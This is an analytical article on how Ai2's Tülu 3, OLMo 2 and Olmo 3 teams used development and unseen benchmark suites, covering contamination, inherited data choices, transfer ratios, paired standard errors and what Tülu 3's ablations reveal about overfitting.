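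This process slightly narrows the sense in which the evaluations were unseen. The team kept Tülu 3's own scores hidden, but anyone who saw the exploratory results knew that the previous recipe did badly on DeepMind Mathematics. That is useful to someone choosing mathematics data, even if it doesn't help them compare two candidate mixes.

Separate prompts also make failures harder to interpret. When a gain on MATH does not appear on DeepMind Mathematics, the cause may be the new problems or the new style of prompt. Both are failures to generalise, but a developer would fix them with different data.

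### How the team made IFEval-OOD

IFEval-OOD is the most controlled comparison in the suite. IFEval uses only 25 kinds of constraint, few enough for training data to cover them all. OOD stands for "out of distribution", meaning that the test differs from the model's training data.

Lambert and colleagues assembled 52 new constraints in six categories. They collected some by asking a group of researchers for ideas and wrote the rest themselves. One constraint requires an emoji at the end of every sentence. Another requires each word to start with the next letter of the alphabet, returning to A after Z.

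For five of the categories, the team combined each constraint with 10 prompts from WildChat, a collection of real conversations between users and chatbots. Because Tülu 3's training data also included material from WildChat, the team used prompts that were not in the training set. Human annotators checked each combination because some made no sense, such as a request to paraphrase a sentence that contains no names while mentioning at least 23 people. Where fewer than five prompts remained for a constraint, the team paired more by hand. The sixth category consists of prompts written from scratch, such as a request for a 14-row data table with a special character in one of the fields.

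IFEval-OOD keeps IFEval's structure and scoring method but shares none of its constraints. If new data raises the IFEval score and leaves the IFEval-OOD score unchanged, the format can't explain the difference, and the data most likely taught particular constraints. The change in scores from one version of the model to the next is more informative than the absolute scores, because the new constraints may be harder.

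A new benchmark also allows fairer comparisons with other companies' models. No other developer could have tuned a model on IFEval-OOD before Ai2 published it, whereas GPQA and MMLU-Pro were already public. The weakness of IFEval-OOD is that some of the people who wrote its constraints also worked on Tülu 3 and knew what the test would contain, though they had not seen the scores.

### The missing safety benchmark

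Lambert and colleagues say they have no unseen safety evaluation. Their development score for safety averages six benchmarks that test whether the model refuses harmful requests. Two of the six also test whether it answers harmless ones. One of these two, XSTest, mixes 200 unsafe prompts with 250 safe prompts that only look unsafe.

For all six, a single classifier, WildGuard, classifies responses as refusals or not. Safety data could therefore raise the score without making the model safer in other situations. The model might learn to recognise well-known jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around its refusals), or to phrase its refusals in a way that WildGuard detects. The unseen suite could expose such a narrow gain in mathematics or code, but there are no unseen safety evaluations to compare with.

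Withholding one of the six benchmarks would have helped only partly. Do-Anything-Now combines jailbreak templates with harmful requests from HarmBench, another of the six, and all six use the same judge. A better unseen suite would use new requests, new kinds of jailbreak and a different way of judging the responses. Without one, the safety score shows that Tülu 3 does well on these six tests, but not how much of that the team achieved by fitting them.

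### GSM8K: one benchmark in both suites

OLMo 2's development and unseen suites use different questions from the same GSM8K test set. Walsh and colleagues call the 200 development questions GSM* and describe the benchmark as only partly held out. They say they report final results only on the other 1,119 questions, but an appendix table lists all 1,319 for the final evaluation. The discrepancy matters little because the 200 questions are 15% of the total. If the score on them were 6.5 points too high, the overall score would be only about 1 point too high.

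The training data matters more, because the midtraining mix included GSM8K's own training questions, a version of each one rewritten by another language model, and imitations of the questions. Walsh and colleagues say they designed some of this data specifically to improve the GSM8K score. A good score on the 1,119 questions therefore supports the claim that OLMo 2 can solve new GSM8K problems, but no broader claim about mathematics.

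The main results table lists GSM8K as "held-out" alongside AGIEval, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. The team kept only the other three out of development entirely, so readers should treat GSM8K differently. This is unfortunate because GSM8K is the only one of the four that mainly tests mathematics, the focus of most of the team's midtraining effort.

### Benchmarks that change roles

The same benchmark can be in the development suite for one model and unseen for the next. The table shows how Ai2 used seven benchmarks in Tülu 3 and in the base models of the two later families.

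| Benchmark | Tülu 3 | OLMo 2 base | Olmo 3 base |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | Development | Unseen, except for 200 questions | Development |
| BigBenchHard | Development | Unclear | Unseen |
| BigCodeBench | Unseen | Not used | Development |
| AGIEval English | Unseen | Unseen | Not used |
| DeepMind Mathematics | Unseen | Not used | Unseen |
| MMLU-Pro | Unseen | Unseen | Unseen |
| LBPP | Not used | Not used | Unseen |

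BigBenchHard's status in OLMo 2 is unclear. An appendix describes the benchmark as held out, but the list of tasks beside that description doesn't include it.

These changes are not necessarily a problem. Tülu 3 is a recipe for finetuning, while the OLMo 2 base model comes from pretraining and midtraining, and a team can consult GSM8K for one set of decisions and not for the other. But the claim that GSM8K is unseen then applies only to the base model. To build OLMo 2 Instruct, the chat version, Walsh and colleagues applied the Tülu 3 recipe and evaluated the results on most of Tülu 3's development suite, including GSM8K and BigBenchHard. They also plotted GSM8K scores during reinforcement learning. OLMo 2 Instruct's GSM8K score is therefore a development score, even though the base model's score is partly unseen.

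Knowledge can also pass from one project to the next, through both people and data. Several people worked on both Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, and people who spend months trying to raise a GSM8K score learn which data helps. OLMo 2's midtraining mix also includes TuluMath, 230 million tokens of synthetic problems and solutions. Ai2 made it by asking a language model to write problems suited to many different imaginary people, the same method it used to make mathematics data for Tülu 3. If GSM8K scores helped to establish that method for Tülu 3, they had some influence on OLMo 2's midtraining before the team drew its 200 questions.

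A similar question arises for BigBenchHard in Olmo 3. Ettinger and colleagues judged candidate midtraining mixes partly by how well the resulting models responded to further training, and their suite for finished chat and reasoning models includes BigBenchHard. If those trials included BigBenchHard, its scores may have influenced the midtraining data, even though nobody ran the base model on it.

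A benchmark that moves between the development and unseen suites from one model to another can still count as unseen for a particular model if the team did not use its scores to compare that model's candidates. But it provides weaker evidence that the team's general approach would work on a test the team had never used. MMLU-Pro and DeepMind Mathematics provide better evidence of this, since neither has been in the development suite of any of these models.

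### When one benchmark derives from another

MMLU-Pro has a different weakness because it grew out of MMLU, which all three projects use for development. Both ask multiple-choice questions about academic subjects, so data that makes a model better at picking lettered options will probably raise both scores. Data that covers the subjects in MMLU will probably do the same, whether or not the model learns more about anything else.

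Random guessing scores about 10% on MMLU-Pro, compared with 25% on MMLU, and MMLU-Pro requires more reasoning. A model that has learned to eliminate implausible options, or has memorised which letter goes with an MMLU question, should therefore gain less on it. But MMLU-Pro is still similar to MMLU, and Lambert and colleagues found, as they expected, that scores on the two are correlated. GPQA showed a different pattern, and they paired MMLU with GPQA when they compared development and unseen scores skill by skill.

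Because MMLU-Pro is so similar to MMLU, it is more informative when its score fails to rise with MMLU's. If a new data source raises only the MMLU score, the gain was probably very narrow, or the model had seen MMLU's answers. If both scores rise, the developer can rule out only the narrowest explanations. A rise on GPQA as well would be stronger evidence of a broad gain, and a rise on a test without answer options would be stronger still.

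### Reading the questions without the scores

Decontamination seems to conflict with keeping a suite unseen, because removing training examples that overlap with the unseen benchmarks requires comparing the data with the benchmarks' questions. For OLMo 2, Walsh and colleagues compared FLAN, a large collection of instructions and answers, with the training, validation and test examples of every task in their evaluation suite. They deleted any FLAN document in which at least 10% of the word sequences matched one of those examples.

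An evaluation suite can remain unseen even if a program searches the training data for text matching its questions, because the search reveals nothing about how well a model answers them. Skipping the search would be worse, since an unseen suite is useless if the model has memorised the answers. If anything, the search makes the test slightly stricter, because it also removes some harmless text that happens to resemble the questions.

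The risk is that people start to use the questions for something else. Someone who reads 50 problems from DeepMind Mathematics can write training problems in the same style, and a model trained on them will improve on the benchmark even though nobody has looked at a score. The search for overlap can also influence which data a developer chooses. If it shows that one data source overlaps with an unseen benchmark far more than the others do, what remains of that source after cleaning probably still resembles the benchmark, and the developer might be tempted to include more of it.

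A sensible rule is to give the decontamination program access to the unseen questions but withhold them from anyone who writes or selects data, including any language model that generates it. The suite then remains unseen in both scores and content. If the data team has read the questions, the suite can still detect selection bias, because the team didn't use its scores to choose between mixes. But it can no longer reliably detect benchmark-specific gains, because the team could have written data to suit both suites.

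Decontaminating training data is far from enough to make an evaluation suite unseen, as OLMo 2's handling of GSM8K shows. Its decontamination procedure for FLAN also removed text that matched GSM8K's training questions, but OLMo 2 deliberately added those same questions to the midtraining mix.

### Choices that come with borrowed data

Developers rarely select all of their training data themselves. Ai2 took 3.71 trillion of the 3.90 trillion tokens (95%) in OLMo 2's pretraining mix from DCLM-Baseline, a filtered collection of web pages that Li, Fang and colleagues introduced in *DataComp-LM* (2024). About half of the midtraining mix was a more strictly filtered version of the same collection. Ai2 chose this collection after other people had selected its web pages.

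Those earlier decisions can make a benchmark less unseen than it looks. Suppose the makers of a dataset try ten filters and keep the one that gives the best TriviaQA score. Ai2 then trains on the dataset, never looks at TriviaQA during development, and reports it as unseen. Ai2 has done nothing wrong, but TriviaQA scores have influenced nearly all of the pretraining data.

Whether this happened in OLMo 2 depends on which benchmarks Li and colleagues used to evaluate their data. To rely on the unseen scores, a reader would need to compare those benchmarks with the four that OLMo 2 held out: AGIEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro and TriviaQA. A benchmark on both lists is unseen only with respect to Ai2's own choices. If a benchmark is only on OLMo 2's list, the claim that it is unseen is stronger but still not complete, because borrowed data often contains data borrowed from other sources.

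Building a new dataset doesn't entirely remove the problem. Ettinger and colleagues prepared their own web data for Olmo 3, but their filtering rules closely follow DCLM's. They also trained a classifier to rate the quality of web pages, and its examples of good text include the two collections DCLM used for its classifier, one of explanations from Reddit and one of instructions with answers. Any preference these choices built into DCLM-Baseline may therefore persist in Olmo 3.

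Synthetic data also raises the question of whether a suite is unseen. OLMo 2's mathematics data includes problems generated by GPT-4o and text rewritten by Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. OpenAI and Alibaba, which made these models, had their own development benchmarks.

Tülu 3 inherits the most, since it starts from Llama 3.1, which Meta had already pretrained. If Meta used MMLU-Pro to help choose the pretraining data, for example, then Tülu 3's MMLU-Pro score partly reflects that choice. This matters a great deal for the absolute score but much less for a comparison between the full finetuning mix and the same mix with one source removed, because both versions start from the same Llama model and inherit the same advantage. An unseen suite can therefore still provide good evidence about a developer's own data choices, as long as the inherited part is the same in every model compared.

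### After the results are published

An unseen suite loses some of its value when the developer publishes the results, which developers should still do. Lambert and colleagues reported Tülu 3's unseen scores and explained why their models lost points on DeepMind Mathematics. Anyone planning the next model can read the explanation and choose data accordingly. Ettinger and colleagues later treated the same benchmark as unseen for Olmo 3. They had not run their new base model on it before release, but Ai2 already knew how its earlier models had scored.

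The risk of selection bias from this is small. A team may compare hundreds of data mixes by their development scores, but each release adds only one set of unseen scores, and luck can have very little effect on a choice among two or three releases. The bigger danger is that a team learns of a weakness and deliberately creates data to fix it. That data may improve the skill, but it may also fit the benchmark that revealed the weakness, and the team can no longer use the old unseen suite to tell the two apart.

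Judging by their names, Ai2 released the 7- and 13-billion-parameter OLMo 2 models in November 2024 and the 32-billion-parameter model in March 2025. The team could therefore have known the two smaller models' scores on the unseen suite when it trained the largest. But the largest model used the data mixes from November, so those scores came too late to influence the choice of data. The suite was still unseen for that choice, though perhaps not for every training setting.

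Repairs to a benchmark need similar care. Walsh and colleagues reused five of Tülu 3's seven unseen benchmarks to test OLMo 2 Instruct, and note that minor bug fixes in IFEval-OOD make the new scores not exactly comparable with the old ones. Errors should be fixed, but developers who look for bugs among their own model's wrong answers will mostly find the bugs that lowered their own model's score. Rerunning every model on the corrected version makes the comparison fairer but doesn't fully remove this bias.

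A reused suite still supports the claim that the developer didn't select the new model by its scores on that suite. But the developer needs fresh benchmarks from time to time to test whether the model does well on problems that didn't influence the team's goals. For code, Ettinger and colleagues did this in Olmo 3 by moving BigCodeBench into the development suite and choosing LBPP, which neither Tülu 3 nor OLMo 2 had used, as the new unseen benchmark.

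## How to measure overfitting from two sets of scores

Suppose a finished model scores 60% on the development benchmark for mathematics and 35% on the unseen one. The unseen benchmark may be harder, just as LBPP is harder than HumanEval, or its prompt may suit the model less well, so this gap is not evidence of overfitting. A lower score is informative by itself only if the two benchmarks are equally difficult, and few pairs match as closely as GSM8K and GSM1k.

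The change in score that one decision causes on each suite is more useful than the scores themselves. If a developer trains the same model with and without a data source and tests both versions on both suites, the difficulty of each benchmark affects both versions and mostly cancels out. To avoid looking at unseen scores early, the developer can save both models and run them on the unseen suite once all choices are final.

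### The transfer ratio

Let D be the gain on a development benchmark and U the gain on its unseen counterpart, for the same change in training. The transfer ratio is

r = U/D.

If the development score rose, a ratio of 1 means that the unseen score rose by the same amount, a ratio of 0 means that it didn't change, and a negative ratio means that it fell. Selection bias, a benchmark-specific gain or contamination can each cause a low ratio, and the ratio alone doesn't show which one did.

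Researchers have used similar ratios to study other kinds of transfer. In *How Well Does Mathematical Reasoning Transfer Across Languages in English-Centric LLMs?*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) divide a model's gain in a language absent from its finetuning data by its gain in the languages used for finetuning. In *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, Huan, Li and colleagues (2025) compare gains on other tasks with gains in mathematics. Neither paper compares a development suite with an unseen one, but both show how such ratios can go wrong.

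### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A developer tests two sources of mathematics data, A and B, by adding each to the same mix. The development benchmark and the unseen benchmark have 1,000 questions each.

| | Neither source | Source A | Source B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Development score | 50.0 | 56.0 | 56.0 |
| Unseen score | 40.0 | 44.5 | 40.5 |
| Development gain (D) | | 6.0 | 6.0 |
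| Unseen gain (U) | | 4.5 | 0.5 |
| Transfer ratio | | 0.75 | 0.08 |

The development scores give no reason to prefer either source. Most of A's gain carries over to the unseen benchmark, while almost none of B's does. But 0.5 points is only five questions, so the developer needs the standard error of each gain on that benchmark, which measures how much the gain would typically vary by chance.

Both models answered the same questions, so the developer should compare them question by question, as Miller (2024) recommends in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*. Let b be the share of questions that the model gets right only with the new source, and c the share that it gets right only without it. Each question contributes +1, −1 or 0 to the difference. The average is b − c, which is the gain, and the standard error is

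SE = √((b + c − (b − c)²)/n).

Suppose source A turns 125 wrong answers into right ones and 80 right answers into wrong ones. Then b is 0.125, c is 0.080, and the standard error is 1.4 points. Source B gains 95 answers and loses 90, so its standard error is also 1.4 points. The 95% confidence intervals (±1.96 standard errors) run from 1.7 to 7.3 points for A and from −2.2 to 3.2 points for B. A's gain is therefore probably real. B's true gain could be zero or about half of its development gain, but it is unlikely to be the full 6 points.

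It would be a mistake to conclude that A is better than B merely because A's interval excludes zero and B's does not. The developer should compare the two directly. If A's model alone is right on 120 questions and B's model alone is right on 80, the difference is 4.0 points with a standard error of 1.4, which is fairly strong evidence. (If the developer then replaces B with A in the final mix, the benchmark has become part of the development suite.)

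If the developer had treated the two scores as results from separate sets of questions, the standard error of A's gain would have been 2.2 points instead of 1.4. Readers of a published paper usually can't do the paired calculation because they only see the overall scores. They can instead use an approximation from *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025), which compares many pairs of models. For most benchmarks, the paired standard error is close to √(p(1−p)/n), where p is the accuracy of either model. In the example, this gives about 1.5 points.

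The ratio is less certain than the gains, since both of its parts contain errors. If those errors are independent, its standard error is roughly

√(SE_U² + r²·SE_D²)/|D|.

With a standard error of 1.4 points for the development gain too, the ratio is 0.75 ± 0.29 for source A and 0.08 ± 0.23 for source B. It is reasonable to call the first "most" and the second "little", but the errors are too large to tell whether A's ratio is 0.7 or 0.8.

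### How many questions are enough

With only 148 questions, the number Tülu 3 used from BigCodeBench, the standard error of A's gain would be 3.7 points, and the same 4.5-point gain would be statistically indistinguishable from zero. For an 80% chance of detecting a gain at the usual 5% significance level, the true gain must be about 2.8 standard errors, or roughly 10 points on a benchmark of that size.

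Miller makes similar calculations under plausible assumptions. Detecting a 3-point difference takes about 969 questions, even if a model always answers a given question the same way. With 198 questions and one randomly sampled answer to each, the smallest difference an evaluator can reliably detect is 13.2 points. Sampling ten answers to each question and averaging their scores reduces this to 7.5 points.

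Averaging can help even more in an ablation, where the two models are very similar. Wang describes two training runs that began from the same checkpoint and were tested on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software problems. The difference between the runs was 1.7 standard errors when each model answered once, and 3.5 when the results for each question were averaged over five consecutive checkpoints. A developer with a small unseen benchmark can therefore gain some precision by averaging over more answers or checkpoints, though this can't remove the uncertainty that comes from having few questions.

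These calculations assume that the questions are independent. In DROP, a reading benchmark, many questions are about the same passage, so a model that misinterprets one passage can get several questions wrong. Miller found that allowing for this made the standard error about three times as large. IFEval-OOD may have the same problem because it tests each of its 52 constraints with several prompts. If a model either passes or fails all the prompts for a constraint, the effective number of independent questions is closer to 52 than to several hundred.

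The formula also leaves out luck in training that changes many answers together. Magnusson and colleagues trained each of their largest models three times and found that the standard deviation between runs could reach 2 points on most benchmarks for some datasets. If this kind of luck adds a standard deviation of 1 point to each model in the worked example, the standard error of A's gain rises from 1.4 to 2.0 points. If it adds 2 points, the standard error is 3.2, and A's gain is no longer convincing. Training each version more than once addresses the problem directly but is expensive.

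Published error bars often omit some of these sources of noise. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), Messing found that standard errors from typical evaluation pipelines are 40 to 60% too small.

### When the transfer ratio misleads

The ratio becomes meaningless when the development gain is close to zero. If the development score rises by 0.5 points and the unseen score by 1.5, the ratio is 3, but if the development score were one point lower, the ratio would be −3. A reasonable rule is to calculate the ratio only when the development gain is at least three standard errors, and otherwise to report the two gains. Even then, selection bias tends to lower the ratio for a winning data source, because it inflates the development gain but not the unseen gain.

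Scores near the floor or ceiling can also distort the ratio. A model that already scores 96% on the development benchmark can gain at most 4 points there, so its ratio may be high even if much of the gain is specific to that benchmark. If the unseen benchmark is so hard that every version of the model scores near zero, the ratio will be low whatever the model has learned.

Two benchmarks can also have different scales, so that a point on one doesn't represent the same improvement as a point on the other. One can correct for this by dividing each gain by the starting score, or by the distance to 100%, which gives the share of errors that the model stopped making. The choice can change which gain is larger. Yang and colleagues finetuned a model on English mathematics problems, which raised its English score on a set of 500 MATH problems from 74.8 to 79.2 and its average in ten other languages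 from 48.5 to 51.7. The ratio of the other languages' gain to the English gain was 0.73 in points (0.84 according to another table in the paper), 1.16 relative to the starting scores and 0.40 relative to the remaining errors.

None of the three definitions is clearly right. The one that uses points is the easiest to check, and dividing by the starting score can mislead when that score is low. Huan and colleagues, who divide by starting scores, report an index of +741.5% for transfer from mathematics to other reasoning tasks in one finetuned model. Nearly all of it comes from ACPBench, a planning benchmark on which the model's score rose from 10.7 to 69.3. Without that benchmark the index would be about −25%, because the model got worse at coding and medical questions.

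Errors in answer extraction can also look like overfitting. The scoring program has to find the final answer in the model's text, and it marks a correct answer as wrong if it can't read the answer. In the worked example, source B might have improved the model's mathematics exactly as much as source A did. If the program failed to read 9% of the correct answers from B's model, the unseen score would fall from 44.5 to 40.5, and B would look like a clear case of overfitting. Tülu 3's models had a problem of this kind with LaTeX, a notation for typesetting mathematics.

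New data may raise a model's score on the development benchmark mainly by teaching it to respond in the expected form. Yang and colleagues raised one base model's English score on the same MATH problems from 37.8 to 56.6 by changing only the template around the question. Developers should therefore count unreadable answers separately for each model and read a sample of the wrong ones before interpreting a ratio. A model that can't follow the requested format has a weakness, but more mathematics data is unlikely to be the best way to fix it.

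### Decision agreement

The transfer ratio describes one decision. For a series of decisions, a developer can calculate decision agreement, the share of pairs of data options in which the same option scores higher on both suites. Four data mixes make six pairs, and if the same mix scores higher on both suites in five of them, decision agreement is 83%. If the two suites' scores were unrelated, decision agreement would be about 50%.

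Magnusson and colleagues use the same calculation to compare model sizes instead of suites. Their measure, decision accuracy, is how often a small model and a large model prefer the same training data on the same benchmarks. They trained models on 25 datasets, at 14 sizes from 4 million to 1 billion parameters and with three random seeds, for a total of 1,050 models. For each of the 300 pairs of datasets, the correct choice was the dataset whose three largest models had the higher average score.

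The 80% accuracy with 150-million-parameter models is an average over ten multiple-choice benchmarks, and accuracy varied greatly between them. Very small models could predict the better dataset for ARC-Easy. For BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, almost nothing short of a partly trained 1-billion-parameter model did better than chance. None of the eight methods tested that extrapolate from several model sizes gave better decisions for the same computation than ranking models of one size.

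Small experiments can make two suites disagree even without overfitting. If each suite identifies the better option 90% of the time, with independent errors, the two will agree on 82% of pairs of options, with both right on 81% and both wrong on 1%. Before blaming overfitting for an agreement of 80%, a developer should check how often the development suite agrees with itself when the models are retrained with new random seeds.

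Agreement can also be high when transfer is poor. In the worked example, both suites rank source A and source B above no source, so they agree on every pair that the development suite ranks. Yet B's gain almost disappeared on the unseen suite. Decision agreement measures whether the developer would have made the same choices with the other suite, while the transfer ratio measures how much of the gain from those choices carried over.

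### Which benchmarks can detect a difference

Some benchmarks are too noisy to show a real gain. In *Signal and Noise*, Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues (2025) propose identifying them by their signal-to-noise ratio. Signal is the difference between the highest and lowest scores in a group of models trained with similar amounts of computation, divided by the group's mean score. Noise is the standard deviation of one model's scores over its last few checkpoints, divided by the mean of those scores.

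The noise measure needs no extra training. To check that it also reflects other sources of randomness, the team trained ten 1-billion-parameter models with different random starting points and ten with the data in different orders. Benchmarks with more noise between checkpoints also had more noise between these runs.

Across benchmarks, the signal-to-noise ratio explained about 63% of the variation in decision accuracy, while signal or noise alone explained little. The ratio was 1.2 for GSM8K, where the small models could hardly solve anything. Choosing data for 1-billion-parameter models by the GSM8K accuracy of 150-million-parameter models gave the right answer 46% of the time, no better than chance. Decision accuracy for a version of MATH was 51%. AGIEval, part of the unseen suite for Tülu 3 and OLMo 2, had a ratio of 2.5 and a decision accuracy of 59%, so a developer learns very little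 when models this small show no gain on it.

Scoring models by bits per byte raised decision accuracy to 77% for GSM8K, 90% for MATH and 88% for AGIEval. But these figures are for using small models to predict larger models' bits per byte, not how many questions the larger models will answer correctly. Magnusson and colleagues found that answer probabilities from small models predicted the accuracy of larger models well for code but hardly at all for mathematics.

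Wang objects to judging whether a difference is real by the variation between training runs, because this leaves out the luck of which questions a benchmark contains. Heineman and colleagues point out that some benchmarks, such as BoolQ, have little noise from the choice of questions, but their scores vary a lot from one checkpoint to the next. The two measures cover different risks, so a developer needs both. Neither shows whether a benchmark measures the intended skill. For example, a multiple-choice test could have an excellent signal-to-noise ratio because some datasets teach the answer format and others don't.

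### Averages over a whole suite

Averaging makes gains less noisy, but an average over four to seven unseen benchmarks can hide a failure in one skill. Suppose a new mix raises the development score by 3 points in each of four skills, and the unseen scores rise by 5, 4, 3 and 0 points. The average unseen gain is also 3, so the transfer ratio is 1.0, even though the gain in the fourth skill did not carry over.

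The two averages may also cover different skills. A gain in safety would raise Tülu 3's development average but not its unseen average, which would look like overfitting. Developers should therefore calculate gains for each pair of benchmarks and use the overall average only as a summary.

### Comparisons with other developers' models

Suppose one developer's model leads another's by 6 points on the development suite and by only 1 point on the unseen suite. The first developer may have overfitted to the development suite, but it's also possible that the second used the "unseen" benchmarks during its own development, or that the unseen prompts happen to suit its model. The models also differ in size, pretraining data and training method, and any of these could affect one benchmark more than another.

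Yang and colleagues acknowledged this problem in their own survey of released models, and followed the survey with experiments that changed one factor at a time. Huan and colleagues also compared more than 20 released models, then trained a single base model on the same mathematics questions in two ways, by supervised finetuning on another model's solutions and by reinforcement learning. Both methods raised its score on a 2024 mathematics competition from 13% to more than 50%. On IFEval, the finetuned model fell from 69.2 to 42.3, while the model trained by reinforcement learning scored 70.0. Differences in pretraining can't explain this gap, because both versions started from the same model.

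## What Tülu 3's unseen suite revealed about its data choices

After finishing Tülu 3, Lambert and colleagues ran the unseen suite on the final models and on earlier models from the project. The earlier models included the checkpoints after supervised finetuning and after preference tuning, and four 8-billion-parameter (8B) models, each finetuned without one of the data sources. The scores came too late to change any decision, but they show which decisions look different when judged on other benchmarks.

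For each of five skills, the team compared one development benchmark with one unseen benchmark. The published averages exactly match the means across these five pairs, so they leave out seven of the twelve development scores, including safety and GSM8K.

### Persona data and mathematics data

The table shows how much each data source added to the finetuned 8B model's score, calculated as the score with the full mix minus the score without that source.

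| Data source | Development average | Unseen average | MATH | DeepMind Mathematics | IFEval | IFEval-OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persona data | +4.3 | +0.5 | +1.4 | +0.5 | +19.2 | −0.4 |
| Mathematics data | +1.9 | +2.5 | +8.0 | +9.0 | +2.2 | −0.7 |
| WildChat | +1.3 | +1.1 | −0.3 | +1.1 | +2.7 | −3.2 |
| Safety data | +0.4 | +0.2 | −1.1 | −0.3 | +1.8 | 0.0 |

Persona data is synthetic, with a language model writing prompts to suit many different imaginary people. Ai2 made separate sets for precise instruction following, competition mathematics, grade-school mathematics and Python. Leaving out all the persona data lowered the IFEval score from 72.8 to 53.6, the largest change in any of the four ablations. The score on IFEval-OOD, which has the same structure but different constraints, rose from 17.6 to 18.0, so the transfer ratio (the unseen gain divided by the development gain)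 is −0.02.

The mathematics data gave the opposite result. Without it, MATH fell from 31.5 to 23.5 and DeepMind Mathematics from 32.3 to 23.3, a transfer ratio of 1.13. The two benchmarks differ in authors, problem types and prompts, so this is good evidence that the data improved the model's mathematics and not just its score on one test.

Lambert and colleagues give no error bars for these comparisons. The published IFEval-OOD scores are all consistent with a test of 284 prompts, and at that size the standard error of a difference is about 2.3 points. If only the test's 52 constraints count as independent questions, the standard error rises to about 5.3 points. Even then, the upper end of the 95% interval for the persona data's gain on IFEval-OOD is about 10 points, roughly half the gain on IFEval. Random variation between training runs could widen the interval, but it is unlikely to explain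 the whole difference between the two gains.

The persona data did not raise the model's IFEval-OOD score, though a model of this size can improve on the test. The same model scored 20.8 when the team left out WildChat, and 23.9 after preference tuning.

The most likely explanation is that the model learned IFEval's 25 kinds of constraint from the persona data, but little about following constraints in general. Learning those constraints still has some value for users, who often ask for a particular length, format or keyword. But someone who saw only the development scores would have overestimated how much the data improved the model's ability to follow other constraints.

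### How the other sources and the averages compare

Tülu 3's full mix had the best average on both suites. The team would have kept all four sources whichever average it had used, so in that sense its choices generalised, but it would have ranked the sources differently. Persona data adds more than twice as much as mathematics data to the development average, but only a fifth as much to the unseen average. A team deciding which of these two sources to work on next would therefore choose differently depending on the suite it used.

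Nearly all of the persona data's contribution to the development average came from IFEval. The other four development benchmarks rose by an average of 0.6 points.

WildChat raised the average score by similar amounts on the two suites, but the unseen gain is fragile because most of it comes from BigCodeBench, where the score rose from 7.4 to 11.5, a difference of six problems out of 148. WildChat also seems to have lowered the IFEval-OOD score by 3.2 points, though a drop that small could be chance. The drop is surprising because most of the prompts in that test come from other WildChat conversations.

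The safety data had little effect on the average score of either suite. This suggests that it did not damage other skills, but neither average includes a safety test, so the comparison does not show whether the data made the model safer.

The table shows a pattern not visible in the averages: all four sources raised the IFEval score, but none raised the IFEval-OOD score. The full mix is therefore the best of the five versions on IFEval, and it ties for worst on IFEval-OOD. Apart from the persona result, each difference is small, but together they suggest that the finetuning mix fitted IFEval particularly closely.

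Lambert and colleagues conclude that their choices overfitted in precise instruction following, "and to some extent in Knowledge Recall and Reasoning". The evidence for overfitting in knowledge recall and reasoning is weak. The full mix scored 62.1 on MMLU, slightly below the versions without persona data (62.4) and without mathematics data (62.2), and it was not the best version on BigBenchHard either. The choices produced hardly any gain in these skills on the development benchmarks, so there was little gain that could have failed to transfer. A more accurate conclusion is that the choice of sources made little difference to these skills.

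The MMLU scores are also inconsistent. The same finetuned 8B checkpoint scores 62.1 in the ablation results but 65.9 in the comparison of training stages. This difference alone explains why its development average is 64.1 in the first and 64.9 in the second. The ablated models all score between 61.0 and 62.4, so the team probably tested all five versions with an older prompt. If so, the comparisons between them still hold, but MMLU scores from the two sets of results aren't comparable.

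### From supervised finetuning to the final model

After supervised finetuning, Tülu 3 went through preference tuning and then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The next table gives the change in score over these two stages for the 8B and 70B models.

| Skill and benchmarks (development, unseen) | 8B development | 8B unseen | 70B development | 70B unseen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge (MMLU, GPQA) | +2.3 | +3.8 | +4.2 | +4.7 |
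| Reasoning (BigBenchHard, AGIEval English) | −1.9 | +3.1 | −0.7 | +1.8 |
| Mathematics (MATH, DeepMind Mathematics) | +12.2 | +3.1 | +9.3 | +0.1 |
| Coding (HumanEval, BigCodeBench) | −2.3 | −4.1 | −0.5 | +9.4 |
| Instruction following (IFEval, IFEval-OOD) | +9.6 | +6.7 | +1.1 | +1.0 |
| Average | +3.9 | +2.5 | +2.6 | +3.4 |

The averages support the team's claim that the training pipeline generalises. The gain on the unseen suite was about two-thirds of the development gain at 8B and exceeded it at 70B.

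At 8B, the two later training stages raised IFEval by 9.6 points and the unseen IFEval-OOD by 6.7, a transfer ratio of 0.70, which is higher than in the persona ablation. Preference tuning produced nearly all of the IFEval-OOD gain. Tülu 3 therefore got better at following unfamiliar constraints, but probably not because of the data that had raised its IFEval score most.

Lambert and colleagues say that training after supervised finetuning improved performance on the harder unseen reasoning and coding tests, even though the supervised finetuning checkpoints had the best development scores in both areas. This is true of reasoning at both model sizes, but of coding only at 70B, where the BigCodeBench score rose from 12.2 to 21.6. At 8B it fell from 11.5 to 7.4.

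The 70B model went from solving 18 problems to solving 32, and the 8B model from 17 to 11. Wang's approximation gives standard errors of about 3.1 and 2.4 percentage points for these differences, so the gain at 70B is probably real, while the loss at 8B could easily be chance. The test's 148 problems are too few to tell whether the later stages helped or harmed the 8B model's programming.

The mathematics scores are the clearest sign of overfitting in the later stages. The transfer ratio was 0.25 at 8B and 0.01 at 70B, compared with 1.13 for the mathematics data in supervised finetuning.

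### The LaTeX explanation

The gap in mathematics appeared during preference tuning. That stage raised the 8B model's MATH score by 10.5 points and its DeepMind Mathematics score by 0.7. It raised the 70B model's MATH score by 8.6 points and lowered its DeepMind Mathematics score by 0.3. Reinforcement learning then slightly raised both scores for both models.

Lambert and colleagues found the same thing when they trained models on preference datasets with different numbers of unique prompts. On average, adding prompts had a similar effect on the development and unseen suites, but the trends for MATH and DeepMind Mathematics differed. The team concluded that its development process had overfitted to MATH to some extent.

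The Tülu 3 team hypothesizes that the main cause was formatting. MATH often requires solutions and answers in LaTeX. DeepMind Mathematics does not, but the trained models tended to use LaTeX there anyway, both in their reasoning and in their final answers. The team says this often interfered with the reasoning and also caused answer extraction to fail.

Only the first of these would mean the model was really worse at the problems. If the scoring program failed to read correct answers, the model may have improved at mathematics much more than its score did.

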